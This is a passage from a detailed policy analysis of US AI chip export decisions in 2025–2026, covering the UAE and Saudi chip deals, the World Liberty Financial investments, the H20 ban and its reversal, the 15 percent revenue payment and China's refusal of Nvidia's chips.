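The agreement addressed remote access more fully than Sacks did when he defended it publicly. It limited the computing power to approved providers and promised stricter customer checks, and American companies were to run most of the chips. But Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cautioned that American cloud companies have a limited view of what their customers do. They recommended barring Chinese customers from using the chips to train advanced models or for military purposes. They opposed a complete ban because access to foreign cloud services keeps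 Chinese companies dependent on them.

G42 has since begun testing a system that tracks each job on its clusters and lets American partners check that no barred user has access, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Unlike counting racks, this addresses remote access. But the pilot is voluntary and run by the company it monitors, and the embassy gives no results. BIS did not set a numerical limit on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips until November 2026.

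Inspections cannot solve the problem posed by the Emirates' relations with Beijing, because a government that hosts the chips could share what it learns from them or stop admitting inspectors. Under Biden, Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce official, told Sheikh Tahnoon that he could not share technology with both the United States and China and would have to choose. G42 then agreed to remove certain Chinese equipment as part of a 2024 deal with Microsoft. Not all American intelligence agencies were satisfied. *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, cites press reports that the agencies had caught G42 passing on American technology that China used to improve its missiles.

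The United States' main protection against the UAE going back on its commitments is the ability to withhold future chips. AI chips last three to five years, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note, so the United States can punish a breach by refusing to supply replacements. The threat works only if the UAE expects the United States to carry it out and the United States finds out about the breach. The chips already delivered would keep running in the meantime.

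Sacks also replied to the critics more broadly, writing on X that the only question was whether China wished it had made these deals, and that it obviously did (quoted in The Hill's *Trump walks 'geopolitical tightrope' in AI race*). This is a fair point about influence in the Gulf, but it does not settle the dispute over security terms, because China could regret missing out on the deals and still benefit from a poorly guarded data centre.

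### Licences and deliveries

The May announcements did not license any chips. Just Security, a law and policy journal, predicted that the hawks, having lost the first round, might slow the approvals or attach more conditions. The approvals did come slowly. The Times found that the Commerce Department was moving cautiously, and the White House was still discussing the final details of the Emirati agreement in mid-September. It is not clear whether the hawks caused the delay.

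On November 19, 2025, six months after Trump's visit, the US Department of Commerce authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. BIS was still discussing the requirements with the two companies.

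The 35,000 chips approved for G42 were about a third of its reported allocation for one year. They equal nearly 90,000 H100s, based on the conversion for the slightly older GB200. That one approval therefore exceeded the diffusion rule's ordinary three-year cap for the whole country, though it would have been well under the 2027 limit for a reviewed company.

In May 2026, a year after the announcement, the Emirati ambassador said that the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived. Then, on July 10, BIS removed most of the remaining licensing for the Emirates' largest buyers. The rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets these buyers receive AI chips in the Emirates without a licence:

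- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027

The rule sets no limit on quantity. G42 and Core42 must become American companies by the April date or apply again, a condition that resembles Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's advice to favour American-controlled ventures. Other companies in the Emirates still need licences but can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides those requests within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which help decide ordinary licence applications, have no stated role in these decisions.

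The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited the Emirates' military partnership with the United States and their commitment to preventing diversion as reasons for the change in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). It also said that the Emirates had reaffirmed their promise of matching investments in American data centres. Critics returned to the question of remote access, arguing that Beijing could end up renting the computing power, according to Mattone's analysis in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026). The rule did not extend to Saudi Arabia, so Humain still needed licences.

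The campus was still at an early stage. In late October 2026, G42 expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The UAE Embassy gives 500 megawatts for 2026, but 200 matches the plan Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, set out soon after the deal. Those 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the planned total and, by Heim's estimate, enough to power about 100,000 B200 chips.

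### The Emirati money in World Liberty Financial

While the governments negotiated over chips, companies linked to Sheikh Tahnoon were doing business with World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump and Witkoff families had started in 2024. On May 1, 2025, Witkoff's son Zach announced that MGX, an investment company chaired by the sheikh, would use World Liberty's new digital currency to make a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The currency is a stablecoin, meaning that each unit is worth a dollar and the issuer holds dollars or similar assets to back it. The issuer keeps the interest on those assets. At 4 percent, $2 billion earns $80 million a year. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee cite a Bloomberg estimate that about $30 million of that would go to the Trump family.

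Trump announced the chip agreement two weeks later. The Times reported that Witkoff had argued for giving the Emirates access to the chips while his family's company was arranging the cryptocurrency deal, and that a G42 executive was also working for World Liberty. It found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other. The White House and World Liberty denied any connection. The White House said Witkoff had been briefed on the chip talks but "did not participate", and MGX said it had chosen the currency for commercial reasons.

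Sacks's connection to this business was indirect. His venture firm, Craft, had invested in BitGo, which would hold the reserves behind World Liberty's stablecoin. The White House granted him a waiver because it judged the stake too small to affect his government work.

A larger transaction came to light in early 2026. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Senate Democrats rely on. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family companies up front and at least $31 million to the Witkoffs. G42's chief executive and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board. Fortune (2026) quotes a statement that any claim linking the investment to the administration's decisions on chips is "100% false".

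The Senate Democrats list ten decisions that benefited the Emirates after the investment and conclude that these raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Their report is partisan, and its argument rests on timing and on who gained. The payments and the decisions give Trump and Witkoff a serious conflict of interest, but they do not establish why the government approved the chips. One item on the list, the end of the diffusion rule, also benefited many countries with no stake in World Liberty. Humain, a Saudi state company, received approval for the same number of chips as G42 on the same day. The licence-free treatment of July 2026 did go to the Emirates alone, more than three months after Sacks left his post.

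## The H20 ban and its reversal, April to July 2025

In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from shipping its H20 chip to China, and Sacks publicly defended the decision. The ban was still in place in May, while he was promoting chip sales to the Gulf. In July the administration promised to allow shipments to China again, and Sacks defended that decision too.

### The licence requirement

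Pressure to restrict the H20 grew after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that surprised many American policymakers. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the chip, which DeepSeek had used. Chinese technology companies, expecting controls, bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year, according to Feng and Allyn's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (2025). *The H20 Problem*, a study by the think tank Institute for Progress, put the same orders at more than 1.3 million chips still awaiting shipment and estimated that they would more than double China's stock of H20s.

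The administration had spent months preparing a restriction and was ready to impose it in the second week of April. On April 4, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. It is unclear whether he spoke to Trump there. Two sources told Feng and Allyn that the White House put the plan on hold after the dinner, and one of them said that Nvidia had promised new investments in American data centres. A third source blamed part of the delay on a staff shortage at BIS. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, told NPR (2025) that there was no time to waste.

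Any pause was very short. On April 9, the day Feng and Allyn's story appeared, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, according to a company securities filing (Nvidia, 2025). On April 14 the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Goldman (2025) reported in *Trump’s Nvidia deal lays bare the contradictions in America’s AI policy* that Nvidia also announced $500 billion of AI investment in the United States on April 14. The announcement did not keep the H20 on sale.

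The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its speed of connection to other chips, or a combination of the two. The published rules set no limit on either. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a use the export rules already restricted. The Institute for Progress had argued that the size of the orders made this use very likely. To stay below the rule's threshold, the buyers would have had to spread 1.3 million chips over about 500 data centres, with fewer than 2,700 in each. The inference is strong because AI data centres benefit from scale, but it did not depend on inspecting any data centre.

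On April 15 Nvidia said it would take a charge of about $5.5 billion, and its shares fell about 6 percent. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the Commerce Department had confirmed that the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308 chip. In May, Nvidia (2025) reported that the actual charge was $4.5 billion, for unsold H20s and commitments to suppliers. The company had still sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter.

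### Sacks's defence of the ban

Sacks discussed the ban on All-In, the podcast he co-hosts, in an episode released on April 19, *Trump vs Harvard, Nvidia export controls, how DEI killed Hollywood*. He said that memory bandwidth now mattered more than computing power for training and running reasoning models, and that the H20 had more bandwidth than the banned H100. He said there was a view that the H20 was "just frankly too good".

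He attributed that judgement to others, but he also argued for the restriction himself. He asked its opponents whether they would also sell China the far more powerful GB200, and whether they would sell five million of them. If not, they accepted that there had to be a limit and disagreed only about where to set it.

Sacks also thought many Western companies ignored evasion of the controls because it was profitable. He recalled a remark he credited to Lenin, that capitalists would sell the rope to hang themselves with. He wanted fewer loopholes in the limits, more inspections and a larger staff at BIS.

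One of Sacks's co-hosts raised an objection from the technology investors Bill Gurley and Gavin Baker that a ban would push China into making its own chips. Another co-host, David Friedberg, replied that China would keep investing in its own chip industry either way. Three months later, Sacks argued for lifting the ban on grounds similar to the investors' objection.

### Huang's lobbying and the July meeting

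Huang spent the spring trying to get the ban lifted. At the end of April he urged Trump to change the export rules and warned that China was "right behind us" in AI, Fortune reported. He travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and sought allies in the White House, according to OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, a summary of a New York Times report.

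Before the reversal, Sacks had similarly said that China was perhaps three to six months behind in the AI race. PC Gamer reported that the White House clarified he meant Chinese models, not chips. A small gap in models suggests that the chip controls had not held Chinese developers back very much. But if China was close in models and far behind in chips, the United States had the most to lose by selling chips.

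Huang met Trump in the Oval Office on July 10. Two people familiar with the meeting told the New York Times that it lasted nearly an hour and that Sacks sat nearby and supported Huang's case. By the end, Trump had said that Nvidia's chips could return to China.

Nvidia announced the change in a blog post late on July 14, saying the government had given assurances "that licenses will be granted", and Huang repeated the news to reporters in Beijing the next day (Kurtenbach, 2025, *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips*). The licence requirement stayed in force and BIS still had to approve each application, so the White House had promised the outcome of a process that was supposed to judge each one individually. BIS had never turned the April letters into a published rule, so the administration could tighten or loosen its policy without amending the regulations.

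### The case for selling

On July 15 Sacks defended the decision in interviews with CNBC and Bloomberg. Lowe reported that he told CNBC the H20 was a "deprecated chip", a programming term for a product that still works but has been replaced by something better. He told Bloomberg that the United States was not selling China its latest chips but could deny Huawei business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Wccftech quotes him at greater length, saying that it made no sense to hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could win a large part of it with a less capable chip.

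Sacks argues that the H20 is too weak to help China much, and that a Chinese company that cannot buy one will buy from Huawei instead. Those sales would give Huawei money and experience, which it could use to improve its chips and compete abroad. In his view, selling the H20 therefore does the United States little harm and holds back Huawei, its main rival.

In July, Sacks still held his April principle that the best chips should stay out of China, but he no longer applied it to the H20. The chip's memory bandwidth, his main reason for restricting it in April, had not changed.

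Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two further reasons. He said the sales would get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. He also said they were part of a deal with Beijing over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025).

The research firm Rhodium Group saw a larger change behind these explanations. Its paper *Back to the Future* contrasts two ways of setting chip controls. Under Biden, the United States set a performance limit and kept or tightened it, so that the gap with China would widen as American chips improved. Under the approach that Sacks and Lutnick were defending, the limit would rise as Chinese chips improved, because there is little point in refusing to sell chips when Chinese buyers can get equivalent ones at home.

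Export law already has a test for that last point, called foreign availability. According to the Institute for Progress, the Secretary of Commerce must find that a foreign product is comparable in quality and available in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. For the H20, the result depends on how good Huawei's chips were and how many it could make.

### How the H20 compared with Huawei's chip

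Huawei's best AI chip in mid-2025 was the Ascend 910C. It could perform up to 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second and had a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes a second, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Nvidia's H20 could perform 148 trillion, but its memory bandwidth was 4 terabytes a second. On paper, Huawei's chip was more than five times as fast at arithmetic, but the H20 was 25 percent faster at reading from memory.

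China already had a stronger chip than the H20 for conventional training, which gives Sacks some support. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, overstated the H20's advantage when he wrote that it significantly outperformed anything Chinese companies could make, but he was right about memory, which he singled out.

The H20 was probably more than 25 percent better than Huawei's 910C at running models. The Institute for Progress cites a report that the 910C achieved about 60 percent of the H100's performance at this work, and puts the H20's performance 20 percent above the H100's, which makes the H20 about twice as fast as the 910C. Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, added in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that Huawei's chips overheated and had weaker software, problems that specifications don't show. He disagreed that the H20 was obsolete and thought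 reasoning models had made it more useful since its launch.

The number of chips matters as much as their quality. Heim cited projections that Nvidia would sell a million H20s in China. The table compares those chips with two estimates of Huawei's 2025 production, using each chip's peak figures.

| | Total memory bandwidth, million terabytes per second | Total 16-bit arithmetic, quintillion operations per second |
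|---|---|---|
| 1 million H20s | 4.0 | 148 |
| 200,000 Ascend 910Cs | 0.64 | 160 |
| 700,000 Ascends, if all were 910Cs | 2.24 | 560 |

By the lower estimate, a million H20s would have given China more than six times as much memory bandwidth as a year of Huawei's production. By the higher one, which overstates Huawei's bandwidth because it counts older Ascends as 910Cs, they would still have given nearly twice as much. Relative to Huawei's chips, they would have added much less to China's capacity for conventional training. So "deprecated" fits the H20 as a training chip, but not as a chip for running models, the use Sacks had stressed in April.

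### What held Huawei back

Sacks's argument depends on Huawei being short of customers, which the administration's own export-control chief had given Congress reason to doubt a month earlier. On June 12, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, testified that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and would deliver most or all of them within China, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025) reports that he said this was less than demand. Kessler also warned against taking comfort in the figure, because China was investing heavily in production and catching up quickly.

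Other estimates were much higher. An analyst at Mizuho Securities had predicted 700,000 Ascend chips for 2025, even though only about 30 percent of the 910Cs coming off the production line worked, TechNode reported. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024, according to The Decoder.

Much of the difference seems to come from chips that Huawei did not make in China. It had used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Each 910C needs two of the dies used in the older 910B, so the stockpile was enough for at most about 1.45 million 910Cs. Rhodium Group reported that the US government put Huawei's capacity at 200,000 chips and that projections that included these dies reached 700,000 or more. In April, Sacks had cited some 3 million TSMC dies as an example of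 how Chinese companies got around the controls.

Heim said that a million H20s would be five times what Huawei could produce, but if the higher estimates are right, they would be only about 1.4 times as many as Huawei's 700,000 Ascends. In that case, Huawei would have been a bigger competitor than Kessler told Congress.

Huawei would still have had enough buyers. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. By then, SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, could make enough dies to replace them, but Huawei would lack the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. The United States had banned exports of that memory to China in December 2024. Epoch AI, a research organization, also says memory limits Huawei's production. It estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026,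 and that with Chinese-made memory alone the figure could stay around 1 percent through 2028.

When a company can sell everything it makes, a competitor's arrival does not reduce its sales. Most H20s would therefore have added to China's computing power in 2025 without replacing Huawei's chips. Sacks could still have denied Huawei market share, as he described, without reducing its revenue. If Huawei and Nvidia were the only suppliers, a million H20s alongside 200,000 Ascends would cut Huawei's share from 100 percent to 17 percent, even if Huawei sold as many chips as before.

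Selling H20s might have helped Huawei abroad. Kessler expected nearly all Ascends to stay in China because Chinese companies wanted them. If those companies could fill their data centres with H20s instead, and Beijing allowed Ascends to be exported, Huawei would have more chips to offer the foreign buyers Sacks was trying to keep on American technology.

The case for depriving Huawei of customers is stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease by 2030, and a company that knows it has buyers can commit to new factories before then. Losing some of a market worth about $15 billion a year to Nvidia could slow that investment. But the Chinese government was also funding the industry's expansion and could offset lost sales with subsidies. Controls on the memory and manufacturing equipment that Huawei needs would restrict its growth more directly, whether or not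 Nvidia sold chips in China.

### Whether software would keep buyers

Lutnick's argument about addiction relies mostly on CUDA, the software platform that developers use to program Nvidia's chips. Rhodium Group agreed that CUDA was far easier to use than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and that Chinese developers, who needed to work quickly, would prefer Nvidia for the time being. The difficulty of switching away from CUDA is the best evidence that H20 sales would have had some lasting effect.

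But Huawei was reportedly building software that would let models written for CUDA run on its Ascend chips. It had done something similar with phones. Its HarmonyOS operating system first ran Android apps, which gave developers time to rewrite them, and in 2024 Huawei released a version that no longer depended on Android. This shows how a company can keep its customers' existing software while preparing to replace it. But making CUDA programs run well on a different chip is difficult, and the phone example does not prove that Huawei could do it.

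The ban had also weakened Nvidia's hold on its Chinese customers, however good its software was, because it showed that Washington could stop deliveries at any time. A Chinese company that relied only on Nvidia in March 2025 could not get new chips in April. Heim said that the big Chinese cloud companies were buying Ascends alongside Nvidia's chips because they did not know when Washington would next cut them off.

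Rhodium Group argued that tying the export limit to China's progress would give the Chinese government a reason to keep supporting Huawei. Whenever Huawei's chips improved, the United States would also have to allow better American chips into China.

Chinese companies also weren't free to choose chips on price and convenience alone. China's planning agency had issued energy-efficiency rules in 2024 that technically barred new H20 installations, although it had not enforced them strictly. In December 2025, Sacks conceded that the Chinese government had "figured that out", referring to the plan to take business from Huawei (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

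### Chips for rare earths

Lutnick's other reason, the supply of rare earths, had little to do with competition in AI. China had tightened its rare earth exports in April, during the tariff dispute with the United States, and the resulting shortages threatened factories around the world. If restoring supplies required selling the H20, the sale could be worthwhile even if it helped China.

Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether there was such a bargain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate in June, just after trade talks in London, that the United States would not trade chips for rare earths. In July, Rhodium Group notes, officials said for the first time that they had always meant the H20 ban as a bargaining chip. The government notified Nvidia of the ban on the day the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent, which fits that explanation. But the government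 had told Nvidia it was worried about supercomputers, and Sacks had defended the ban on security grounds. Officials had also spent months preparing the restriction before that round of tariffs began.

The bargain is also hard to reconcile with the argument about addiction. If buying H20s would make China dependent and weaken Huawei, Beijing should have been reluctant to accept them, let alone to give up rare earths in return. Both reasons can be true if Beijing wanted chips quickly and cared less about the later harm. Still, by offering the H20 as a concession, the US government acknowledged that China valued it.

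Democrats in Congress objected to the bargain itself. Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and three other senators wrote to Lutnick on July 28 that the United States should not trade away technological advantages as negotiating concessions, and complained that nobody had consulted Congress, according to Senator Warner's office (2025). Krishnamoorthi and Representative Gregory Meeks made the same complaint in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. They worried about the effect on allies, whom the United States had been asking to restrict their own exports to China on security grounds. Such requests become harder to make when Washington lifts its own restrictions in exchange for minerals.

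### The letters from Moolenaar and former officials

Opposition also came from Trump's own party. Moolenaar, who had supported the ban, wrote to Lutnick on July 18 to question the reversal. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he argued that the H20 should be judged by how far ahead it was of the chips Chinese companies could get at home in large numbers. He said people who called it outdated were wrongly comparing it with what Americans could buy. He cited Kessler's figure of 200,000 Huawei chips against more than 14 million AI chips that American companies were expected to install in 2025.

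This answers Sacks's point that the chip was "deprecated", because a chip two generations behind the newest American ones can still be the best available in China for running a model. Moolenaar also argued that standards were a reason not to sell the chips. DeepSeek gives its models away, and if Chinese developers used American chips to make free models that the rest of the world adopted, the United States could lose the market for models even if it won the market for chips.

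Moolenaar's alternative was close to Sacks's position in principle. He proposed a limit that would move with Chinese technology and stay only slightly above it, rather than a complete ban. In August he added a cap that would hold China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of America's, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*. The cap addresses the number of chips, which Sacks's argument leaves out. Heim likewise said that if he could ask for one thing, it would be a smaller quantity, because selling 200,000 H20s would be very different from selling a million.

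Twenty former officials and policy specialists wrote to Lutnick on July 28. The signatories included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and David Feith, formerly of the National Security Council. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), they called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities". Like Sacks in April, they stressed how well the chip ran models and how important that had become for developing better ones.

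They also argued that H20s would compete with American companies' outstanding orders for Blackwell chips, because both chips use many of the same components and factories. This is a good argument against making new H20s, but it doesn't apply to the finished ones that Nvidia already had in stock and had written off in the spring, since nobody could turn those into Blackwells.

The signatories expected the Chinese military to use the chips or the models running on them. They cited China's policy of adapting civilian technology for military purposes and a State Department statement that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services. This evidence makes some military benefit likely but doesn't show how large it would be. The military probably needs only a small share of China's chips and could get those first even if the United States sold none, so H20 sales may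 have more effect on how many chips civilian companies can get.

Finally, they warned that the 24 other countries that needed licences for chips like the H20 could now ask for the same treatment, and that China, having got one restriction reversed, might press for the removal of others.

The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment on the July 28 letters, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision to Allow H20* (2025). In August Trump called the H20 obsolete and said that Huawei had a similar chip. He was again comparing the chips' quality and did not address the shortage of supply. Nvidia wrote on August 15 that the controls "didn't slow China" and had only held back American technology (Tom's Hardware, 2025).

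Three months is too short to test that claim, especially for companies that had stockpiled H20s over the winter. The same article mentions that Chinese companies had smuggled in a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips over the previous three months. Companies that resort to smuggling have not found enough of what they need at Huawei.

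## The 15 percent payment and China's refusal of the H20, August to October 2025

In July 2025 the White House promised Nvidia licences to sell the H20 in China again. Before the government issued any, Trump asked for a share of the proceeds. He told reporters on August 11 that he had wanted 20 percent of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China in return for "a release" from the export controls, and that Jensen Huang had talked him down to 15 percent. White House officials confirmed that AMD would also pay on sales of its MI308 chip, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s chip deal sets new pay-to-play precedent for U.S. exporters*.

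The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, dates the agreement to August 6 and the Commerce Department's approval of the licences to August 8. BIS seems to have had little to do with the payment. Some of its career staff, including lawyers, learned of it from the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). A BIS official said the licences did not list the payment as a condition. Jeannette Chu, a former BIS adviser, asked how the administration would make sure officials still judged applications on their merits.

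Sacks had no visible part in the payment and does not appear to have defended or criticised it in public. When the administration promised the licences in July, he stressed that the H20 was not "the latest and greatest", SupplyChainBrain reported. The Inquirer's article on the payment cites his general argument that exports reduce the pressure on China to improve its own chips.

The payment did not help that case. To earn as much per chip after giving up 15 percent, Nvidia would have had to raise its price by almost 18 percent, which would have made Huawei's chips more attractive. It could have absorbed the cost on the H20s it had already written off, but less easily on new ones.

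Trump defended the deal by calling the H20 obsolete and saying that the country should get something for letting Nvidia sell it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" that the government could extend to other industries. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi replied that if the chips threatened national security, the government should prohibit their sale, not make money from it.

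Krishnamoorthi's objection is hard to answer, because a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military. A government could reasonably accept a small risk for a large enough gain, but by Trump's account the 15 percent figure came from haggling. Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under Biden, was more worried about later licences. He told Export Compliance Daily that agencies wanting the money would have a reason to approve sales that harmed national security.

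### The law on charging for exports

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods "exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has applied it broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Court struck down taxes on export shipping documents and on insurance for export voyages because they burdened the act of exporting. The Court allowed a general tax on company income, even when the company mostly exported. The 15 percent payment applied only to sales in China, so it looks much more like the taxes the Court rejected.

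The government may charge exporters for a service, but the charge has to match their use of it. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports because it worked like a tax, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* recounts. A share of revenue has the same weakness, because the work BIS does on an application does not increase in proportion to the price of the chips.

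The administration offered little legal defence in August. Fortune (2025) reported that the Commerce Department was still working out the details, and the department did not respond to Export Compliance Daily's questions. *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, suggests the administration could argue that the chips are not "exported from any State", because Taiwanese factories make many of them and ship them from Taiwan. Dong (2026) writes in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that some court decisions support this narrower reading, but the Supreme Court has not settled the point.

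The Taiwan argument does not answer the second objection, because the Export Control Reform Act bars any fee "in connection with" an export licence application, wherever the chips are made. The government could reply that the payment was a separate bargain, since the licences did not mention it. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing under Biden, thought the legal authority was unclear even for a side deal. Trump had also himself linked the two by describing the payment as the price of permission. The Congressional Research Service found that no court appears to have interpreted the fee ban. For the H20, the ban still looks like a stronger objection than the Export Clause.

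Dong adds that only Congress can levy taxes, and that a charge meant to raise general revenue is a tax whatever the president calls it.

These arguments matter only if someone takes them to court. Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay, and they could have lost their licences if they had sued and won. Dong thinks others could sue, including cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers and states that tax Nvidia's profits. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, after the administration had moved on to a 25 percent charge on the more powerful H200. They asked to see the company's records but did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement.

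### What the payment would have raised

Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors on August 27 that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it. The company warned in a filing that such a request could expose it to lawsuits and favour competitors that did not have to pay, Fortune (2025) reported. By November officials expected "15% or more" but had still published no regulation, according to a later Nvidia filing.

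In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025; the company's financial year runs ahead of the calendar), Kress also said Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in October if geopolitical problems eased. Nvidia left those sales out of its official forecast, and sales on that scale did not follow.

| | H20 revenue | 15 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| August guidance for the quarter, low end | $2 billion | $300 million |
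| August guidance for the quarter, high end | $5 billion | $750 million |
| Reported sales in the quarter | about $50 million | about $7.5 million |
| Total sales under the August licences, reported in early 2026 | about $60 million | about $9 million |

The quarterly figure comes from Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and the total comes from *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report. Sales in the quarter were 1 to 2.5 percent of what Kress had said was possible. Some outside forecasts had been higher than hers. PYMNTS cites an estimate that the two companies' payments could bring the government $2 billion.

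The H20s that Chinese companies ordered in early 2025 averaged about $12,000 each, based on the Institute for Progress's count. At that price, $60 million buys about 5,000 chips. In July, Lennart Heim had cited a projection of one million.

AMD sold far more, reporting about $390 million in MI308 revenue from China in the last quarter of 2025. Fifteen percent of that is about $58 million. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December that the company was prepared to pay if it shipped the chips, according to Reuters' *Lisa Su Says AMD Ready to Pay 15% Tax on Exports* (2025). PolicyRisk's summary of AMD's filings still describes the government's claim to the money as uncertain. It is unclear whether either company paid.

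### Beijing's response

At the end of July, before Trump and Huang had agreed on the payment, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained back doors, hidden functions that could let someone remotely track or disable a chip. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) links the summons to a suggestion by Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, that Nvidia's chips could carry location tracking to combat smuggling. The AI Action Plan had raised the same idea that month.

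Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or "kill switches". A proposal to add tracking gave Beijing a plausible reason to ask whether the H20 already had it, but was not evidence that it did. A buyer could see a location check as surveillance, even if it was meant to reassure Washington that chips were not being diverted.

In August, Chinese officials and state media began to discourage purchases. On August 10, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said the H20 was not green, advanced or safe, and reminded buyers they could refuse it. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that officials had warned companies against using Nvidia's chips in government-related work. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Gordon that private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent would buy the chips anyway because they needed them to develop AI.

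The pressure then spread beyond the H20 and government work. In September the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large private companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

Chinese antitrust regulators also reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the terms on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, according to a summary by Game Industry Library. Nvidia allegedly broke them by supplying the Chinese market with degraded products, as American export controls required.

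Wang's prediction proved wrong for the H20. In November Kress told investors that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. The American licences may also have limited sales, since they covered only some customers. But AMD's sales show that China had not shut out every American AI chip.

### Why Beijing turned the chip down

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remarks may have made the H20 harder for China to accept. In July he had dismissed it as Nvidia's fourth-best chip and talked of getting Chinese developers "addicted". In August the Financial Times reported that senior Chinese leaders had found his remarks insulting and that regulators had then moved to discourage purchases.

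Beijing had good reason to act on Lutnick's remark even if nobody took offence, though wounded pride could explain the timing. Lutnick had announced that the sales were meant to create dependence, and the April ban had shown Chinese companies how depending on Nvidia could hurt them.

China's wish to make its own chips explains more of the refusal. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told the Inquirer that China would keep investing in its own chips even if it bought more American ones in the short run. Refusing the H20 went further, because Huawei could not make enough chips to replace the missing imports. Chinese AI companies would have less computing power for a time, but Chinese chipmakers could count on customers for their new factories. By December, Sacks was saying that China was rejecting American chips to support its own producers, according to *David Sacks on Nvidia*,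 Xony's summary of his remarks.

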